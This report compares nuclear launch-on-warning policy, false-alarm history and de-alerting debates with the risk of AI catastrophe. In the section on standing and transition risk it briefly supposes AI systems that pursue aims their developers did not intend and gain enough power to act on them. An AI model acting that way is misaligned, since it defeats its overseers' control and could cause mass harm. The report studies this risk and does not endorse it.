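# Nuclear deterrence and the risk of accidental war as a comparison for AI catastrophe

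## Deterrence, accidental war and the comparison with AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation severe enough to make the attack not worthwhile. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. For more than sixty years, nuclear-armed states have kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, and their warning and command systems have produced false alarms and accidents. Some of these might have led to an accidental nuclear war, meaning a nuclear war that no government chose with an accurate understanding of events.

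Writers on artificial intelligence took up this history because it is the closest thing to a record of societies living with a technology that could destroy them. The comparison reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Klyman and Piliero (2024) recount in *AI and the A-bomb*, leading machine-learning researchers signed a statement that classed the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and called for reducing it to be a global priority. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 2023 statement compares only the size of the dangers. Judging whether they come about in similar ways requires knowing how the nuclear danger arises.

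### Why a nuclear force has to survive

A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker expects the retaliation to come. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a country's weapons, the country could not retaliate, and its enemy might be tempted to strike in a bad enough crisis. Strategists therefore care less about how many weapons a country owns than about how many would survive a first strike. They call the ability to hit back afterwards a second-strike capability. Admiral James Winnefeld once led NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) writes that stable deterrence depends on no country being able to carry out a successful first strike on another.

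The United States spreads its long-range nuclear weapons over submarines, bombers and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes how vulnerable each is when a warning comes in. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find and can take evasive action. Bombers on a known airfield are easier to hit, but with enough notice they can fly somewhere else. A silo cannot move, so if sensors report warheads heading for it, the president can fire the missile inside or risk losing it. The communications system allows an order to fire within minutes.

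Analysts disagree about how much this would pressure a president. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be slight in most cases. An attack on a few silos would leave hundreds of other missiles, along with the submarines and bombers, and several administrations in a row have had a policy of not relying on a quick launch. They think only a massive attack on the whole force, with a good chance of success, would create strong pressure, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. They still recommend keeping the option of a quick launch. A Russian planner who cannot be sure that the silos will be full when the warheads arrive has less to gain by attacking them, and must consider that an American president might respond within minutes with hundreds of weapons.

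The readiness that helps deter a deliberate attack also makes a mistaken launch possible. Winnefeld sorts the outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president responds at once. A false warning that the president does not act on is a close call. A launch in response to a real attack carries out the deterrent threat. The other two outcomes are the errors he wants to prevent: failing to respond to a real attack, and launching missiles, which cannot be recalled, at a country that has not attacked. Measures against one error can easily make the other more likely. Winnefeld believes a launch order that takes effect a few hours later, and that the president could cancel in the meantime, would reduce the risk of both.

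### Half an hour, step by step

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warheads land. According to Bruce Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020), it requires early detection, a quick decision by the president and a rapid launch by commanders in the field. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer before he became a leading critic of the practice. US officials use the term "launch under attack" and dispute that the two are the same.

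The whole procedure depends on the early-warning system, the satellites, radars, computers and people that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine shortly after it ignites. Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect the missile itself later in its flight. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually these two, should confirm a warning. The reason is that a fault that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause the same false reading in a radar. Waiting for confirmation takes time because the radars cannot detect the missiles until they have climbed into view.

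An ICBM takes roughly thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States, according to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher). *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) breaks down that half hour.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
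| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
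| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | The US silo missiles leave |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

This timeline leaves no spare time, because the last silo missile launches at about the moment the first warhead arrives. By Blair's estimate, the president also learns of the attack and receives the first briefing before any radar has confirmed the satellite reports. The submarines begin firing only after Russian warheads have started landing, and they lose nothing by waiting, so the time pressure comes largely from the silos.

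Estimates vary of how much of the half hour the president has to decide. The timetable allows seven minutes. Blair had earlier spoken of "at most 10 minutes", in a report by The Japan Times (2017). Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ because Lewis first subtracts the time it takes to establish that the attack is real, whereas Blair lets the president deliberate while the radars are still confirming it. All these figures are reconstructed from procedures and exercises. According to Chambers and colleagues, officers have recognised every past false missile warning before a president had to decide whether to use weapons, so nobody has timed an actual decision. They also insist that a president may always decline to fire and wait for more information.

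Blair's timetable also assumes a launch from Russian soil. A submarine off the American coast is far closer, and if its missiles took less than about eighteen minutes to arrive, they would land before the launch order had gone out. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected. A quick launch from the silos may be impossible against such attacks, and deterrence then has to depend on the weapons that survive.

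### Four routes to an accidental war

A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. The war it could cause depends directly on launch on warning, because a government that waits for the first detonation cannot retaliate against an attack that isn't real. Dumbacher points out that current US policy allows the president to wait and "ride out" an attack, but this means absorbing a nuclear strike if the warning is true.

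A weapon or command accident begins in a country's own forces. A bomber may crash with its bombs aboard, or the command system may transmit the wrong order. Blair writes that he personally knew of an exercise in which US Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He mentions this in a footnote, without giving a date or saying how it ended, so it is little more than testimony. An accidental detonation would lead to war only if someone mistook it for an attack.

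In an unauthorised launch, people with physical control of nuclear weapons fire them without a valid order. Much of the American system exists to prevent this, including the coded locks, called permissive action links, that have been used on weapons since the 1960s. Even the president's sole authority to order a launch, which critics now see as a danger, began partly as President Truman's attempt to limit what his generals could do.

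In a misread crisis, leaders misjudge what real events mean, which can happen without any malfunction or disobedience. In the middle of a war, with little time, a government may misunderstand the aim of an enemy strike and answer with a "limited" strike that kills far more people than it intended and provokes a reaction it did not foresee. Chambers and colleagues consider this a greater risk than a massive launch on a false alarm, and Dumbacher reports that most analysts now agree.

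The routes to accidental war can combine. Human analysts guard against false alarms partly by asking whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation. This gives them a strong reason to doubt a faulty reading in a quiet week, but may give them a reason to believe it during a confrontation, so a false alarm and a misread crisis together are worse than either alone. A near miss is an event that did not cause the catastrophe but could have done so had some circumstance been different, and that circumstance is often what else was happening that day.

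### Standing risk and transition risk

All four routes stay open as long as the weapons and procedures exist, so accidental nuclear war is a standing risk, which adds up year by year. A transition risk comes from moving from one situation to another, and people run it once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling the two kinds state risks and step risks. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs a state risk, because every further minute gives the sniper another chance. A soldier who crosses a minefield runs a step risk, which ends when he reaches the other side and is not halved by running twice as fast.

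A standing risk gives people a reason to leave the dangerous situation sooner. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, explains that there is no general presumption for hurrying or waiting when the risk comes from a transition, and that the outcome depends mostly on how well prepared people are when they make it. A society may face both kinds of risk at once. Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder in which people wait before a dangerous transition while exposed to a background danger. The best time to go is when the proportional rate at which safety is improving equals the rate of background risk. Before then, waiting improves safety by more than the background danger reduces it.

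In this report, AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of a large war or worse that AI systems cause through misalignment, accident or misuse. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. AI catastrophe is broader than existential catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes to be human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A disaster that killed tens of millions and left a world able to rebuild would count as an AI catastrophe.

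One tradition treats the danger from AI as a single transition. At some point people build systems more capable than themselves. If those systems have the wrong aims and enough power to act on them, the outcome may be final; if they are safe, the worst of the danger is over. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of such a "step risk". In 2014, Bostrom made the more guarded claim that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the jump to it was fast. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares creating it to heart surgery, where the patient accepts a considerable chance of dying during the operation to escape a disease whose small daily risk adds up. A footnote concedes that there may be a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, though Bostrom expects the reasoning to hold in that case too.

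Others think the complication matters, because if powerful systems come to run in hospitals, banks, armies and power grids, they will pose a standing risk, with no point at which the danger has passed. Bostrom mentions a 2024 model by Jones in which AI brings faster growth but also a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people keep running it. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust in institutions, wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Unlike in Jones's model, harms in the early years make later years more dangerous.

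The two pictures may both be partly right, with a dangerous transition followed by a lasting danger. How much of the risk is of each kind matters a good deal, because decades of nuclear experience are most directly relevant to a risk that recurs every year.

### What the comparison is supposed to settle

The first question is whether past near misses predict disaster. A long list of alarms that ended harmlessly can look like a run of luck that must end some day, or like safeguards that have worked repeatedly. The same two readings apply to AI systems that have misbehaved without causing a catastrophe.

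Nuclear history may also show whether dangerous arrangements persist after people recognise the danger. In May 2000 George W. Bush, then a candidate for president, called the capacity for quick launch an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War and warned that it might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute. Yet the end of the Cold War had not changed the alert status of the Minuteman missiles, the American silo force, as the Archive noted in a 2019 collection. The implications for AI depend on whether this was for good reasons or because of rivalry and habit. Companies and governments are now settling into their own AI practices under competitive pressure, and it would be useful to know how hard such practices are to undo.

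The last question is whether nuclear remedies would work for AI. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants to find the "permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would be glad to see its rivals use. The post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) goes further and applies deterrence itself to AI, arguing that one state's loss of control over its AI would endanger all the others. Klyman and Piliero think the two technologies are more different than alike. Nuclear controls relied on features such as scarce materials, a small number of owners and a weapon that can stay locked until somebody gives an order. Each remedy would need something in AI that serves the same purpose.

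## Policy documents: why missiles are still kept ready to launch

American officials recognised the danger of launch on warning before they had the equipment for it. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower, told him that infrared sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before losing them. At about the same time, a planning board of the National Security Council pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. Its members doubted that the planned warning systems would be reliable enough, and thought it essential to avoid firing missiles on a false warning. Both papers are in the National Security Archive's declassified collection, which shows how launch on warning went from an idea to an option in the American war plan over the next two decades.

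### How the option entered the war plan

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, strongly opposed launching missiles on warning of an attack. A witness later recalled him telling a general that the United States would never do this while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive. But the Minuteman missiles he was buying were very well suited to launching on warning. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first twenty, once on normal alert, could all launch within thirty seconds.

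By 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to keep the missiles from launching. They considered "fire on warning" the best military answer. It was "politically unacceptable" for the time being, but they thought the objections might weaken as warning systems improved. According to a White House memo from the following year, half of the initial reports from one radar system were false, whereas a new infrared satellite might produce one false alarm a year. The satellites came into service in the early 1970s. Blair, a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times.

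At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the policy vague so that Moscow would be unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. That year, analysts at the RAND Corporation recommended developing the ability to launch on warning, so that no enemy could count on destroying the missiles in their silos. They advised against announcing it, because they expected fierce opposition to a policy under which an accident could start a nuclear war.

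The Carter administration then reviewed the option in detail. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1978 that it might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders doubt that a first strike would work, but that the country could not depend on it to save the missiles. The president would have very little time to decide, and if communications with the president failed, someone else would need the authority and expert knowledge to decide within minutes. The analysts accepted that a president could decide that quickly, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A later review kept the option as an "interim measure" to strengthen deterrence, but not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

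Launch under attack entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. A week later William Odom urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to have the Pentagon withdraw it. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, thought the warning system was not good enough to establish that American silos were under attack. The American missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty, and could still provoke a major Soviet response. If the president then ordered a larger strike, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the American warheads arriving in the second. The Archive's editors think the memo probably got no further than Brzezinski's desk, although a serious false alarm occurred a month later.

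In the 1980s the option grew to include bombers and submarines. A 1981 Pentagon report suggested that it would probably fail, since Soviet submarines might hit the command system three and a half minutes after their first missile broke the surface. President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but must leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. Throughout these papers, officials defend the option mainly for its effect on Soviet planners, so doubts about whether it would work in a war weakened their case less than one might expect.

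The interim measure lasted partly because the permanent solution was never built. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, describes the failed plan in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). The Pentagon wanted to move 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Nevada and Utah refused to host them, and the Air Force eventually put 50 into existing silos. Soviet records later showed that as late as 1991 Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to destroy the silos in the way American planners had feared. The planners could not have known this for certain, but one of the original reasons for the posture was a mistaken estimate.

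### What the end of the Cold War changed

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with the missiles due for retirement under the new START treaty. He also ordered short-range nuclear weapons home from ships and from ground forces abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Neither country's bombers normally carry nuclear weapons today.

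The arsenals also shrank, from about 70,300 nuclear warheads worldwide in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) says arms control treaties made the American and Russian cuts possible. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, when the United States was dismantling more than 1,000 warheads a year, compared with 69 in 2023.

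The missiles that remained in service were kept on alert. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States, Russia, Britain and France together keep about 2,100 warheads ready for use at short notice. In 1994 Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the team reviewing nuclear policy to consider eliminating US land-based missiles. According to von Hippel, officers on the Joint Staff revolted, a letter of protest leaked to a Senate committee, and a group of generals reprimanded Carter. He dropped the idea and never returned to it, even as secretary of defense.

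President Obama tried to end launch on warning and failed, but his administration did cut the warheads on each Minuteman III from three to one. It did this to make the silos less attractive targets, because an attacker would on average have to use more than one warhead to destroy each American warhead. The cut also helped the United States comply with New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia. Under the treaty, the United States reduced its deployed Minuteman missiles from 450 to 400, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but the Air Force kept all 450 silos.

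### The position in 2026

The Federation's researchers also write the Nuclear Notebook, a series on the world's arsenals in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most of the figures below come from three editions that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues published in 2026: *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The count of Russian silo missiles comes from the *Bulletin*'s table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*.

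| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | About 3,700 | About 4,400 | About 620 |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 400, with 50 more silos in reserve | About 126 | More than 100 in three new silo fields (Pentagon estimate), plus older ones |
| Normal readiness | Silo missiles can launch within minutes | Silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes | Nearly all warheads in storage away from the missiles |
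| Stated policy | Keeps the option of launching under attack but does not rely on it (2022) | May use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking (2024) | Counterstrike if the country suffers a nuclear attack (2026) |

The American missile in this table, Minuteman III, first went on alert in 1970. An overhaul that ended in 2015 extended its life to 2030, and senior officials wrongly insisted that no further extension was possible and that the country needed a replacement, the Sentinel. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, in which the office that manages Minuteman III concluded that the missile could keep running until 2050. This conclusion became public only after it was clear that Sentinel would be late. The Air Force says time has run out, and Davis told the Senate Armed Services Committee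 that its older forces had "no remaining margin". Both accounts may be partly right, because the missile performs well but the Air Force has had to cut back its test flights to save parts.

The Air Force originally assumed that it could reuse Minuteman's copper cables and refurbish its silos for Sentinel. It now has to lay more than 7,500 miles of fibre-optic cable and rebuild the silos. By July 2024 the projected cost had reached $141 billion. The law requires a formal review of an overrun that large, and in that review the Pentagon certified that the programme should continue. The Air Force had planned a first test flight for 2023 and now expects one before March 2028. The first operational missiles, once due in 2029, may not be ready until 2033. Congress responded by authorising $3.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, $1.2 billion more than requested.

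New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russian officials still say they will keep to the limits if the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. Arming bombers would take hours or days, arming submarines would take months, and changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take several years.

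The US Air Force says it is ready to put extra warheads back on Minuteman III missiles if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a digest by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, reports that a Minuteman test in March 2026 carried two warheads. The Air Force occasionally ran such tests while the treaty was in force, so this flight does not prove that anyone has decided to add warheads. Adding them would make each silo a more valuable target and give the president more to lose by waiting.

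Russian practice is harder to establish than American practice. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as warning systems improved, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian forces, maintains that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. The 2024 doctrine permits launch on warning but does not require it. An order from Putin probably also needs the signature of the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, a check that the American system lacks. Russia has put about 198 of its long-range missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder to hit, but about half of its land-based warheads are still in silos.

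### Is China adopting launch on warning?

The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launching missiles on warning of a nuclear attack, a practice whose Chinese name translates as "early warning counterstrike". Its evidence includes hundreds of new silos for missiles that can launch quickly, a growing early-warning network with probably five satellites by early 2025, and exercises in which Chinese crews respond to a warning of nuclear attack. Kristensen and colleagues, who quote these Pentagon reports, also describe an exercise from November 2021 in which instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from the account whether the unit had nuclear or conventional missiles.

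Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that this is a change of policy. China may want to be able to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without intending to launch on a warning alone. Its warheads are mostly in storage, and its missiles cannot carry out a nuclear counterstrike without them. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that President Xi, having purged the officers who ran the missile force, would hand warheads over to the military in normal times.

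There is fairly strong evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but only weak evidence that it has decided to do so. That may not be very reassuring, since American crews practised launching on warning for years before the option was added to the war plan. Launch on warning would also be an awkward policy for China, which promises never to use nuclear weapons first, because a launch on a false alarm would be a first use.

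### "Hair trigger" or merely ready

Officials object strongly to the phrase "hair-trigger alert". Admiral Charles Richard, when he led US Strategic Command, said it was "not a thing", and compared the missiles to a car in a driveway, which is ready to go but does not drive itself away. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021) explains that crews have to decode an order, authenticate it, target the missile and unlock it, and argues that the president should wait if the data are unclear. The argument for keeping the option to launch is the one Chambers and colleagues make, that it leaves an attacker unsure of success.

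Critics reply that most of these safeguards address a different danger. *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024) focuses on an authorised launch that turns out to be a mistake. Locks and codes don't help if the president gives a valid order because of a false warning. Von Hippel relies mainly on the account of General George Lee Butler, the first head of Strategic Command (1992 to 1994). Butler said that planners had to be able to destroy 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces and realised they could not guarantee this if the president waited out an attack, so they built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

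Butler knew the system from the inside, but he was describing plans for a much larger arsenal more than thirty years ago. Chambers and colleagues, writing in 2019, expected the pressure to be slight in most cases. The 2022 policy review, still the most recent, also says the United States does not rely on launching under attack. Von Hippel grants that this would help a president who knew the subject well resist pressure to launch, but doubts it would help one who did not.

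Officials and their critics agree that launching on a false alarm would be far worse than waiting. But the option to launch on warning deters an enemy only if there is some chance that the president would use it, and the president would have to decide before knowing whether the warning was true. The benefit therefore cannot be separated from the risk. Officials can reasonably answer that even a small chance of launch is enough to deter a massive attack. Whether the option is worth the risk then depends on how likely such an attack would be without it, given that submarines could retaliate in any case.

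### Proposals for de-alerting

De-alerting means physical or procedural changes that make a weapon take longer to launch. The mildest proposals change only the launch order. Winnefeld's version, "decide under attack", is a delayed order that the president could still cancel. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues that cyberattacks have made such changes more urgent, because an intruder could feed a fake attack into the warning system. It cites MIT simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a Russian first strike, so the United States would lose less by waiting than planners assume.

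They also admit that an enemy might prevent the cancellation by faking a convincing attack and then cutting the president's communications. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the plan because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

Physical measures go further. Crews could lock a switch in each silo so that nobody could fire the missile without first going to the silo, or remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. China has kept most of its warheads in storage for decades. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it does not need missiles on alert in peacetime because it can hide launchers in tunnels across a vast mountainous area and be sure that some will survive.

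One serious objection to such measures is that they are hard to verify. A country that gives up the ability to launch quickly wants to know that its rival has done the same. Inspectors could probably confirm that a warhead was in storage, but it would be much harder to confirm that a switch was still locked an hour after they left, and they could not confirm a change in a secret war plan at all. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Both have now ended, so a de-alerting agreement would also have to restore inspections.

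Critics of de-alerting also fear a race to put the weapons back on alert. If both countries kept their warheads in storage, each might fear in a crisis that the other would finish reloading first and attack. If one started to move its warheads as a precaution, the other might think it was preparing to attack and hurry to catch up. American officials were discussing vulnerable missiles in 1971, and the National Security Archive's editors see a related danger there, since raising the alert level to protect the missiles could alarm the Kremlin and make war more likely.

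Meeting one of these objections makes the other harder to meet. A locked switch can be undone quickly, which reduces the risk of a race to re-alert, but it is nearly impossible to verify. Removing warheads is easier to verify but takes far longer to reverse. The danger of a race also depends on how much a country would gain by finishing first. It would gain very little if the other side had submarines at sea that could retaliate whatever happened to its silos. De-alerting the silos while keeping the submarines on alert is therefore safer than de-alerting everything, though it gives up the chance of destroying some targets early.

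Von Hippel favours two other remedies. One is to fit missiles with explosive charges that could destroy them in flight after a mistaken launch. The Air Force already does this on test flights, but leaves the charges off armed missiles because it fears an enemy could obtain the code that triggers them. The other is to scrap the silo missiles, as former secretary of defense William Perry also recommends. This would remove the weapons that create the time pressure, and nobody would need to verify their alert status.

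### Why the posture has lasted

Every American warhead has an assigned target, and von Hippel believes that missiles are still kept ready to launch because Strategic Command has put covering all those targets ahead of avoiding a mistaken launch. Butler's account supports this explanation for the early 1990s, but the explanation fits the origins of launch under attack less well. Officials adopted that option mostly to impress Moscow, and according to a Carter-era review, the targets for the land-based missiles did not serve "any specific objective". Target coverage seems to have become a reason for keeping the option after it already existed.

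The Air Force and its contractors also have an interest in keeping the missiles. The clearest example is the revolt against Carter in 1994, and false claims that Minuteman III could not last beyond 2030 helped to justify a very expensive replacement. Congress requires the Air Force to keep 400 missiles deployed. But these interests better explain why the missiles still exist than why they are kept ready to launch quickly, since the Air Force could in principle keep them in their silos and give up the option of firing them early.

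Fear of the other side helps explain why missiles are still kept ready to launch. In the late 1970s, American intelligence reported that 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and Brzezinski passed this on to the president. Today the United States and Russia both insist that being able to launch before an attack lands is necessary and stabilising. Kristensen and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that China would want the same protection. Even a country that doesn't expect an imminent attack may keep its missiles ready because it doesn't want to be slower to launch than its rivals.

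Finally, launch on warning has never failed in a way that the public could see. When officers catch a false alarm in time, there is no wreckage, and supporters can fairly say that the system worked. By contrast, after accidents with nuclear-armed bombers in Spain and Greenland, Congress restricted the military's training, and Dumbacher notes that the Air Force is no longer allowed to fly training missions with real nuclear weapons. This suggests that visible accidents make restrictions more likely, although bomber flights were also easier to give up once the country had missiles.

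Defenders of the posture reject an assumption shared by all four explanations, that the original reasons for it have gone. They argue that Russia still has enough warheads to attack the silos, that China is building more warheads, and that the uncertainty Reagan's directive prescribed is as useful against both countries as it was against the Soviet Union. In their view, the posture has lasted because it still serves its purpose at an acceptable risk.

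### Whether AI practices would be as hard to undo

Some people take this history as a lesson for AI that a hazardous arrangement outlasts the reasons for it once rivals and institutions depend on it. Launch under attack fits this pattern in several respects. The Pentagon adopted it in 1979 as an interim measure, partly because of a mistaken estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, and three presidents or presidential candidates have criticised something close to it without removing it.

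The reductions are strong evidence against any general rule that such arrangements are too entrenched to change. The nuclear-armed states got rid of more than four fifths of the world's warheads, even though they also faced armed rivals and had institutions that depended on those weapons. In 1991 two leaders took thousands of weapons out of service within weeks, without a treaty requiring it.

Still, the cuts came after the rivalry between the two countries had collapsed, and they removed weapons that neither side needed for retaliation. Both sides found it harder to give up the ability to launch their remaining missiles quickly, because they thought it protected those missiles. Now that the rivalry is back, stockpiles available for military use are growing again. If AI follows the same pattern, companies and governments may abandon risky practices when competition eases or when the practices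 give them no advantage, but keep those that make them faster than a rival. One case is weak evidence for this forecast, and AI accidents may be much more visible than a false alarm in a command post.

Early objections may not stop a practice from taking hold. Odom objected when launch under attack had been in the war plan for only a week, but it made no difference because the satellites, missiles and trained crews were already in place. McNamara had more success for a time by refusing to make it policy. But he also approved a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles that could launch almost at once, and his successors, who did not share his objections, inherited the missiles.

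## Case records: false alarms in missile warning

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre woke William Odom with a call reporting that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm: a radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Launch under attack had entered the war plan two days before the call, and Odom wrote his memo against that option a few days after it.

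*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how American officers deal with a doubtful warning. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote the report after investigating the false alarms of June 1980. Duty officers at four command posts first hold a missile display conference, a call in which they compare what they can see. The posts are NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup site in Maryland. If the warning might be real, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers, who can order steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, brings in the president. Nobody had ever called one when the senators reported in October 1980.

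### Thule and the moon, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon. The radar calculated an object's distance from the time a pulse took to return. Its designers had not allowed for echoes from 240,000 miles away, which take more than two seconds to return, and the computers identified the late echoes as missiles in flight.

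The warning reached NORAD's headquarters, but there is no good evidence that it reached President Eisenhower. NORAD officers quickly understood that it was false. In the usual account, one of them asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York for a meeting of the United Nations. Khrushchev was certainly in New York that week, but the claim that an officer asked about him comes from later recollections. Engineers then changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

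### Exercise data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), NORAD was testing software on its warning computer when the test data crossed over to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce how this happened. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which *False Warnings* calls a distortion. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money for one.

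The false data went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a top secret report that no nuclear-armed aircraft prepared to fly and no nuclear force went to a higher state of alert. The report is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). By contrast, two later accounts describe a military response: Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he could hardly have hoped to hide an alert that hundreds of crew members would have known about.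 The later accounts may have mixed in the events of the following June, when bomber crews did board their planes.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon began to doubt the warning within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the officers received some satellite and radar data directly, and those sensors were working normally and showed no launches. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may have different end points. According to a heading in the National Security Archive's 2020 collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", but this must be a slip for "no attack".

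NORAD barred staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned, and later moved testing to a separate site. Brown found the episode reassuring overall, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that America's top leaders had not known about it at the time. Hart asked NORAD about this too, and its officers replied that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

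### Who phoned Brzezinski?

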